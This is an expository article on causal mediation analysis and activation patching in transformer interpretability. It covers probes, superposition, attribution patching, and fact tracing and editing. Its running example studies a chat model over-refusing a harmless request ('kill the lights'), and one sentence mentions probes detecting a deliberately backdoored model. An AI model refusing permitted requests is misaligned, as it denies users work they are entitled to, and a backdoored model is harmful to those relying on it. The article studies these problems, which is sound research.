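# Causal mediation analysis and feature-based methods in neural network interpretability

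## Background: causes inside a neural network

Researchers use causal mediation analysis to find which internal parts of a neural network carry the effect of an input to an output. They alter one part while the network runs and measure how the output changes. With feature-based methods, they first express the network's internal numbers in terms of a large set of learned units, called features, and then look for the causes among them. Both approaches belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, which in a large language model is encoded in billions of unlabelled numbers.

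Statisticians and epidemiologists developed mediation analysis to study how treatments affect people. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, credits its wider use on neural networks to Vig and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to score individual neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. According to recent surveys, any causal claim about a network should be backed by an intervention. Researchers still disagree about which units to intervene on.

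### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current chat models. When a chat model receives the prompt "How do I kill the lights?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens here are roughly "How", "do", "I", "kill", "the", "lights" and "?". The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

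An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector opens the residual stream for its position, a running sum to which every layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers take their input from it and add their output back. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$ (attention and MLP), then the stream after layer $\ell$ is

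$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

leaving aside some normalisation steps that rescale the vector on the way into each part.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information moves between tokens only through heads, and only forwards. So nothing at the position of "kill" can reflect the word "lights", which comes later. At "lights", a head can bring in information from "kill", and the network can then compute that the phrase is about a switch.

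The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list is a neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), heads mostly route and combine information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts, though the division is rough.

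After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If "Sorry" gets a much higher logit than "Sure", the model will probably begin a refusal, so the difference between those two logits is a reasonable single-number measure of whether the model will refuse.

Layers, heads and neurons are a network's components, the parts it has by design. An activation is any number or vector the network computes while processing an input. Transformers are convenient for causal experiments because their residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can delete or replace one component's term and let the rest of the computation run. Transformers are also very large. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times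 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Causal graphs, interventions and mediators

A causal graph shows which variables influence which. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). The notation distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X equals x, a difference that ordinary statistics can obscure. For example, people who have just taken aspirin report more headaches than people who have not, but giving aspirin to a random group would not give them headaches. An intervention doesn't have to be made by a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines it as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way.

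A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some of its effect. Pearl's example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Any improvement is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change produced by giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at its untreated level.

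The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug alone does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient recovers. Neural networks contain many nonlinear steps, so there is no reason to expect the effects to always add up in them.

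In people, the measurement also requires the same patient to be both treated and untreated, an obstacle that Pearl takes from the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland. This is not a problem with a neural network, because a researcher can run it on one prompt, store every activation, then run it on another prompt and copy a stored value into the second run. The most detailed causal graph is also fully known, because it is the list of computations the network performs, and every component in it is a possible mediator. That graph is too large for anyone to read, so interpretability researchers want a much smaller one whose nodes are meaningful and which still predicts what the network does.

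### Harm, or a word that goes with harm

Suppose the model refuses to explain how to kill the lights. Chat models do sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In one possible causal graph, the prompt produces an internal representation of the request as harmful, which leads to the refusal. In another, the word "kill" raises the logit of "Sorry" without any representation of harm. Mueller and colleagues open their survey with a similar question, asking whether a refusal was mediated by a concept of toxicity or by a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that relies on the concept to generalise far more safely. Ordinary test prompts are a poor way to distinguish the two, because harmful requests so often contain words like "kill".

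Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in three open chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The positions were the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmless prompts that the models refused were, on average, closer to those for accepted harmless prompts than to those for refused harmful ones, which correctly reflected that the prompts were harmless. At the last formatting token, they were closer to those for refused harmful prompts. The formatting tokens seem to matter to refusal. Without them, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests instead of 96.0%, and refusals fell by less in the other two models.

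Clusters of activations show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They computed a "harmfulness direction", the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, and a separate direction for refusal. They took harmless instructions, appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and added one direction or the other to the activations. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model's answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". This difference is evidence that the two directions represent different variables.

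This is good evidence that the models represent two variables where earlier work had often assumed one. It is weaker evidence about why a model refused any particular prompt. Adding a direction shows what the network does when someone changes that variable, but the variable may have had little influence in the original run. The results also come from only three small models from 2023 and 2024, so they may not generalize.

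### What a probe can and cannot show

An easier way to look for a representation of harm is to train a probe. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activations contain information about the label.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the fact that researchers train the probe after the network, without involving the network's original task. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), found that networks encode properties incidentally. They built datasets on which a certain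 property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict it from the trained networks' activations.

A probe can even appear to detect a concept that is absent from the activations. In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the activations encoded only a second property that the main task required, and not the concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance, when the concept and the property were uncorrelated in the data, and it rose with the correlation. Similarly, in research on refusal, a "harm" probe trained on prompts in which harmful requests mention killing may only be detecting the word "kill".

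The classifier can also learn the task itself. In a 2019 test that Belinkov reviews, Hewitt and Liang assigned labels at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Nonlinear probes often had high raw accuracy but lost most of their advantage after the subtraction. Simple probes do better on this test, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses the information.

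A linear probe may be enough for someone who only wants to detect a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detected the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a ranking score where 50% is chance) above 99%. For claims about causes, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis and then testing it by intervening on the model.

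### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A concept here is a property that one can describe in words. Neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare in these models, though some neurons in image models come close. A single harm neuron would make the cause of a refusal easier to test, because one could switch the neuron off and see whether the refusal goes away.

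The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with the others. In a layer with two neurons, for example, each activation is a point on a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. The network fits three concepts into this plane by placing their directions 120 degrees apart: music at (1, 0), violence at (−0.5, 0.87) and lighting at (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the activation by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the products, and treats a negative total as zero.

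| What is active | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Music reads | Violence reads | Lighting reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violence and lighting | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence, with neuron 2 forced to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single concept comes through cleanly, but two together come through at half strength and all three cancel out, so the scheme works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. The last row matters for causal work because it shows that switching off neuron 2, which helps represent both violence and lighting, does not remove violence. It leaves a faint, equal mixture of violence and lighting, even though lighting was never in the input.

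In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network learned to keep the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so features can interfere with each other far less than they do in two dimensions. There is even less reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

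There is also evidence of superposition in real language models, though it is less clear-cut. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes early-layer neurons that respond to the phrase "social security" and to many other things. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but a sum over several does, because their other triggers do not overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Some concepts do not lie along single directions; the days of the week, for instance, can form a circle.

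### Where to begin the search

If neurons are unreliable units and there are infinitely many directions, a researcher has to choose what to test. Some researchers intervene on the network's layers, heads or neurons one after another and keep those that change the output most. Others name a variable in advance, such as the harmfulness of a request, use labelled examples or a hypothesised causal graph to find the directions that represent it, and intervene on those directions. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary, and then test which of those features influence the output.

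## How causal mediation analysis is done on a network

The basic experiment, whichever units are tested, is to copy a stored value from one run of the network into another. Papers differ in which run receives the value and in the name given to the result.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be the clean prompt, which is the input under study, and let $x'$ be the counterfactual prompt, a changed version of it. A mediator takes the value $M(x)$ on the clean prompt and $M(x')$ on the counterfactual one. $Y(x, m)$ is the output when the network processes $x$ while the researcher holds the mediator at $m$. Without an intervention the mediator takes its usual value, and $Y(x)$ is short for $Y(x, M(x))$. Then

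$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x) - Y(x'),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')),\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x').
\end{aligned}
$$

The indirect effect is how far the output falls when only the mediator is set to its counterfactual value. The direct effect is the difference that remains between the two prompts' outputs when the mediator has its counterfactual value in both runs. The two effects always add up to the total effect, because the output with only the mediator changed is subtracted in the first and added in the second.

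Robins and Greenland published this split in 1992, calling the direct effect "pure" and the indirect effect "total". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates the split with the share of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks that does not occur through high blood pressure.

One can also measure the mediator's effect while the rest of the network processes the counterfactual prompt. Pearl defines the indirect effect this way, since the patient in his example gets the aspirin but not the drug. He combined it with Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect, which he renamed the "natural" direct effect. His two effects come from different ways of splitting the total effect, so they need not add up to it.

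| Quantity | Formula | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the mediator, rest of the network on the clean prompt | $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$ | total indirect effect, natural indirect effect |
| Effect of the mediator, rest of the network on the counterfactual prompt | $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$ | pure indirect effect, natural indirect effect |
| Effect of everything else, mediator at its counterfactual value | $Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x')$ | pure direct effect, natural direct effect |
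| Effect of everything else, mediator at its clean value | $Y(x) - Y(x', M(x))$ | total direct effect, natural direct effect |

Readers cannot tell from the word "natural" which quantity an author means. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives both splits the same pair of names. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity in the top row. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues do the same in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), but point out that Pearl used the term for the other quantity.

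The sign convention also varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues subtract the intervened run from the normal run, as in the formulas above, so a mediator that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. Pearl subtracts the reference run from the intervened one, so a head that supports a behaviour can have a positive effect in one paper and a negative effect in another.

### Activation patching, step by step

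Activation patching is the standard way to measure these effects in a network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for it.

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. To study an over-refusal, the researcher might use "How do I kill the lights?", which the model refuses, as the clean prompt and "How do I dim the lights?", which it answers, as the counterfactual prompt. Ideally, both prompts have the same number of tokens, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

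Patching finds only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Using an Italian translation as the counterfactual prompt locates where the model represents the language of the text, while using "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Neither pair would reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that represents that the answer should be a place. Similarly, the pair about lights would miss any component that responds equally to "kill" and "dim", even if the refusal depends on it.

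Next, the researcher chooses the mediators. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse ones, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or MLP outputs. Neurons are finer still, and the same procedure works on learned features. Patching the residual stream narrows down where the relevant information is, but it doesn't show which component produced it, because the stream contains the output of every earlier layer.

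The replacement value usually comes from the counterfactual run. Researchers who have no suitable counterfactual prompt often ablate the mediator, setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a network may never produce it in normal use, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, however, that the average may also be a value that no input produces. Both kinds of ablation also remove everything the activation contributes, including information irrelevant to the question.

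Researchers can also create the counterfactual input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones when testing how GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, recalls facts. With noise, the effects of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak did not stand out with swapped words, and across several versions of the experiment it was two to five times higher with noise.

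On another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. One head that normally helps by detecting a repeated name appeared to do harm when the researchers used noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's usual mechanisms. They describe their evidence as tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping words instead.

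Finally, the researcher needs an output measure. For the refusal, this could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences to probabilities, because components add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability a lot or hardly at all. With only two possible tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 moves the probability from 50% to 88%, but going from 5 to 7 moves it only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't reflect contributions too small to change the top answer.

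Logit differences can also mislead. If the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, a patch that damages the network indiscriminately will reduce that confidence and look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

The researcher runs the network on both prompts, stores the activations, and then does another run for each mediator with the replacement value copied in. Noising puts the counterfactual value into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts the clean value into the counterfactual run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour on these prompts, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. A denoised activation also contains the results of all the clean computation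 before it, so a component late in the network can sometimes restore the behaviour by itself.

Noising measures the indirect effect as defined above, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the current default. It is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which are networks trained to score a chat model's replies. The library uses the preferred reply as the clean input and the rejected reply as the counterfactual one. For cases without such a pair, it offers zero ablation, with a warning that this pushes activations outside their normal range.

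### One small network, two answers

Noising and denoising can give different results even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the clean input is $x = 1$ and the counterfactual input is $x = 0$. A mediator computes $M = 2x$, a bypass around the mediator carries $B = x$, and the output is $Y = M + B + MB$.

| Run | $M$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
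| Noising: clean run with counterfactual $M$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising: counterfactual run with clean $M$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total effect is 5. Noising lowers the output from 5 to 1, which gives $M$ an indirect effect of 4 and leaves a direct effect of 1. Denoising raises the output from 0 to 2, which gives $M$ an indirect effect of 2 and leaves a direct effect of 3. Pearl's definitions give an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of 1, which add up to only 3.

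The choice between noising and denoising can change how mediators rank. If another mediator had an effect of 3 by both methods, $M$ would rank above it under noising and below it under denoising. Both calculations are correct, and it is an open question whether either one isolates what $M$ contributes.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for each mediator and each pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing every head takes 144 passes per pair. Testing every neuron in a model with a million neurons would take a million. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced a much faster approximation based on gradients.

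The gradient $\partial Y/\partial M$ is the rate at which the output changes when the mediator changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant, the effect of a large change would be the rate multiplied by the size of the change. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, with the gradient taken in the clean run:

$$Y(x, M(x')) \approx Y(x) + \big(M(x') - M(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}.$$

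Subtracting both sides from $Y(x)$ gives an estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \big(M(x) - M(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}.$$

If the mediator is a vector, the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives $M(x)$ and $M(x')$ for every mediator. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network, then gives all their gradients. The total is three passes, however many mediators there are.

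In the small network above, $\partial Y/\partial M = 1 + B$, which is 2 in the clean run. The mediator changes by 2, so the estimate is 4. This equals the noising result because the output is linear in $M$ when $B$ is fixed.

The estimate fails when the clean value lies on a flat part of the function. Take $Y = \min(M, 1)$, with $M$ going from 2 in the clean run to 0 in the counterfactual run. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But at $M = 2$, a small change in $M$ leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. Something similar happens in an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token, because small changes in its input hardly affect the attention weights.

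Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the counterfactual value to the clean value:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \big(M(x) - M(x')\big) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\Big|_{M = M(x') + t\,(M(x) - M(x'))}\, dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 while $M$ is below 1 and 0 while it is above. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, one averages the gradient over a few points. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which again average ½. Each point adds a forward and a backward pass.

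The repair is exact only if one mediator moves while the rest of the network keeps its clean input. Keeping the amount of computation independent of the number of mediators requires moving many of them together, and the repair is then no longer guaranteed to be exact. If $M$ and $B$ move together in the small network, the gradient for $M$ rises steadily from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. This gives $M$ a score of 3, which matches neither the noising nor the denoising result.

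Because of such errors, attribution patching is better suited to narrowing down candidates than to confirming them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure in which the method scores important components too low. These failures are serious in a filter because researchers don't test the components it removes. Kramár and colleagues modified the method to reduce both failures, proposed following it with ordinary activation patching, and gave a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

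### Effects along edges

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, so the result doesn't show which path carried the effect. Suppose head $A$ outputs the input $x$, a later head computes $C = 3A$, and the network's output is $Y = A + C$. On the clean input 1, $A$ is 1, $C$ is 3 and $Y$ is 4. On the counterfactual input 0, all three are 0. Noising $A$ lowers $Y$ from 4 to 0, an effect of 4.

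To test only the edge from $A$ to the output, the researcher replaces $A$ in the final sum and leaves $C$ at 3. The output becomes 3, so this edge carries an effect of 1. To test the edge from $A$ to $C$, the researcher computes $C$ from the counterfactual value of $A$ and keeps the clean $A$ in the final sum. The output becomes 1, so this edge carries an effect of 3. The two effects add up to 4 because this network is linear.

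In a transformer, the researcher subtracts $A$'s clean output from the input to $C$, adds $A$'s counterfactual output, and recomputes $C$. Path patching applies the same idea to any chosen route through the network.

Pearl described the underlying idea, path-specific effects, in 2001. Each variable on the chosen path receives the changed value from the variable before it and unchanged values from all its other causes. Pearl showed that some of these effects cannot be estimated from population data, even under favourable assumptions, but researchers can compute them directly in a neural network.

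Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look alike when one patches whole components. In one, $A$ affects the output only through $B$. In the other, $A$ has a direct connection to the output, which only path patching reveals, and $B$ also receives $A$'s signal and strengthens or weakens the result.

They also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. In a run on random words, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". Noising also reveals the connection from the head to the neuron, because the circuit still produces "Prize" only if that connection stays clean along with the other two paths.

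A network has far more edges than components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy therefore applied the gradient estimate to edges, multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. They removed the edges with the lowest scores and kept the rest as the circuit. They reported that this beat all previous automated methods for finding circuits, with the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

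### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought these methods into wider use with a study of gender bias, mainly in five versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The experiments on neurons used 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that", made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The counterfactual prompt replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman". The output measure was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1.

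Vig and colleagues expressed effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect in the example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. In an untrained network with the architecture of GPT-2 small, the average was only 0.12, which shows that the effect comes from training. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession, so the effect isn't purely one of gender.

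To measure indirect effects, they ran the original prompt and copied in mediator values from the counterfactual prompt. This is noising, except that the sign is reversed and the result is on a proportional scale. They used Pearl's definition of an indirect effect, which fits this procedure because they treated the change of word as the treatment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the clean prompt as the treatment, so for them Pearl's formula describes denoising.

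Vig and colleagues used neurons and attention heads as mediators. The neurons were single coordinates of the embedding and of each layer's representation, at the position of the profession. For the heads, they used a different set of prompts, Winobias. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. They changed "she" to "he" and replaced each head's attention weights rather than its output.

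The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, replacing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as replacing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Replacing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embeddings or the first layer. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so part of the match comes from leaving them out of the replacement.

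For the heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of replacing them all at once. But the neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while replacing them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

Some of that gap may come from the measure, which uses a ratio of probabilities. Contributions that add in logits multiply in this ratio. Ten neurons that each raise the logit difference by 0.5 have separate effects of about 0.65, which add up to 6.5, but their joint effect is about 147. Neurons could therefore appear to reinforce one another even if their effects on the logits only added up. But Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other measures and found broadly the same patterns.

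The effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In models trained to fill in missing words, whether this pattern appeared depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. Only GPT-2 showed large effects in the embeddings followed by a rapid drop.

Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of heads roughly added up to the total effect. With Pearl's definitions, this requires no interaction, meaning that changing the mediator has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing. The small network above violates this assumption, since the effect of $M$ is 4 in one case and 2 in the other. Vig and colleagues checked the assumption in GPT-2 small by comparing the two effects for every head and every Winobias example. The best-fitting line had a slope of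 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, and accounted for 78% of the variation.

The assumption was a fair approximation for attention heads on these prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts, since changing one pronoun changes the activations only slightly and any interaction is therefore likely to be small. The check is weak support for the assumption when the clean and counterfactual prompts differ more.

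## Searching the network's own components

The simplest candidates for the causes of a network's behaviour are its own components. There are finitely many, so a researcher can test them one by one. Mueller and colleagues consider even an exhaustive search over single neurons straightforward, whereas there are infinitely many possible directions in activation space.

Testing a component such as an attention head also requires no second model, because the network already computes the component's output. To test a direction or a learned feature, researchers first have to find it, usually by training a second model such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder, and that second model can make mistakes.

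The researcher also doesn't need a theory of how the network works. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow in which researchers start from a behaviour and contrasting prompts, then patch repeatedly to remove as many components and connections as they can. They don't have to explain what the remaining parts do until afterwards. For the refusal about the lights, the search can start from the prompts with "kill" and "dim", without any guess about harm.

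### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this approach to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising and takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores every activation. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". In the third, the noise stays, but the researcher restores one activation to its value from the first run and lets the later layers recompute. Meng and colleagues define the indirect effect as the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

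Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

To test whether the MLPs contribute to the large effect of restoring the stream at layer 15, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a restored early activation works mainly by changing what the middle MLPs compute. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. They concluded that mid-layer MLPs recall facts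 about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They then tried to change facts at the location they had found. An MLP's second matrix $W$ turns a vector of neuron activations $k$ into an output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treated $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as a value that holds its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their editing method, ROME, averages the subject's key over several texts to get $k_*$, searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces $W$ with

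$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps interference with other stored facts small. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence that Meng and colleagues had found the right mechanism.

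### Does the location of a fact tell you where to edit it?

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They traced each fact, then used ROME to change it at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest possible rise.

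At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, in that noise was added to the subject and the edit had to restore the correct answer.

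Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a representation carries information about a fact during a run, and that where to change the weights to best alter the answer is a separate question. They do not conclude that the method is wrong. Many layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. That would explain why many layers are good places to edit, but not why edits to GPT-J also worked at layer 25.

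On this reply, causal tracing can still describe where information flows, but researchers lose a method they often use to confirm a location, which is to edit it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

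Later evidence on whether causal tracing finds the best layers to edit is mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirms the weak link between tracing and editing success in more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success had a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. In experiments on Gemma 3 in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures, but the last three layers are a weak baseline. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still uses causal tracing to choose its layers.

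The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 for different phrasings.

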